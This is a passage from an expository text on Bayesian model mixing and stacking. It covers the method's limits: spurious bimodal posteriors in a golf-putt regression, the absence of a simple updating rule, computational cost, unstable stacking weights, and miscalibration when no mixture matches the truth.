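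The posterior's spread can also suggest structure that the data cannot reveal. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 5,988 golf putts, with distance as the only input. Their posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, and they suggested there might be two groups of golfers. But if half of the golfers hole a putt with probability 0.3 and half with 0.7, the record of separate putts looks the same as if everyone had probability 0.5. The objective depends only on the average probability at each distance. The two peaks are therefore evidence that one logistic curve fits badly, but do not show that the groups exist.

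The usual updating rule also fails for the new posterior. A member's weight depends on what the other members forecast, so the analyst can't compute the updated posterior from only the old one and the new observation. The analyst has to keep all the data and solve the problem again.

A posterior chosen for its predictions is also harder to compute. McLatchie and colleagues represent it by a set of parameter values, each of which affects how the others move. They say that simple versions are infeasible for models with many parameters and that the method needs careful tuning. Liu and colleagues need only a one-line change to an existing algorithm, but their proof that the changed algorithm converges requires restrictive conditions on the model.

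Stacking takes less computation, but its weights are unstable in very small samples. Yao and colleagues found that their approximation to leave-one-out forecasts was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

Even with unlimited data, the best mixture may not match the true distribution. In the example with eight normal models, every mixture of two or more is wider than the true distribution. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats a warning by Yao and colleagues that mixtures cannot reproduce data that don't come from a mixture, such as data generated by a sum of effects that each appear in a separate model. When no mixture matches the truth, the new posterior's intervals are generally not calibrated, though McLatchie and colleagues expect them to be approximately calibrated if the best mixture is close to the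 truth.

A mixture chosen for its log loss can also give worse point forecasts, as in the regressions where half the points lay exactly on the line. Optimizing the mixture's log loss does not directly penalize members that fit badly. An analyst who needs point forecasts should therefore choose the mixture by squared error, as in the original form of stacking.
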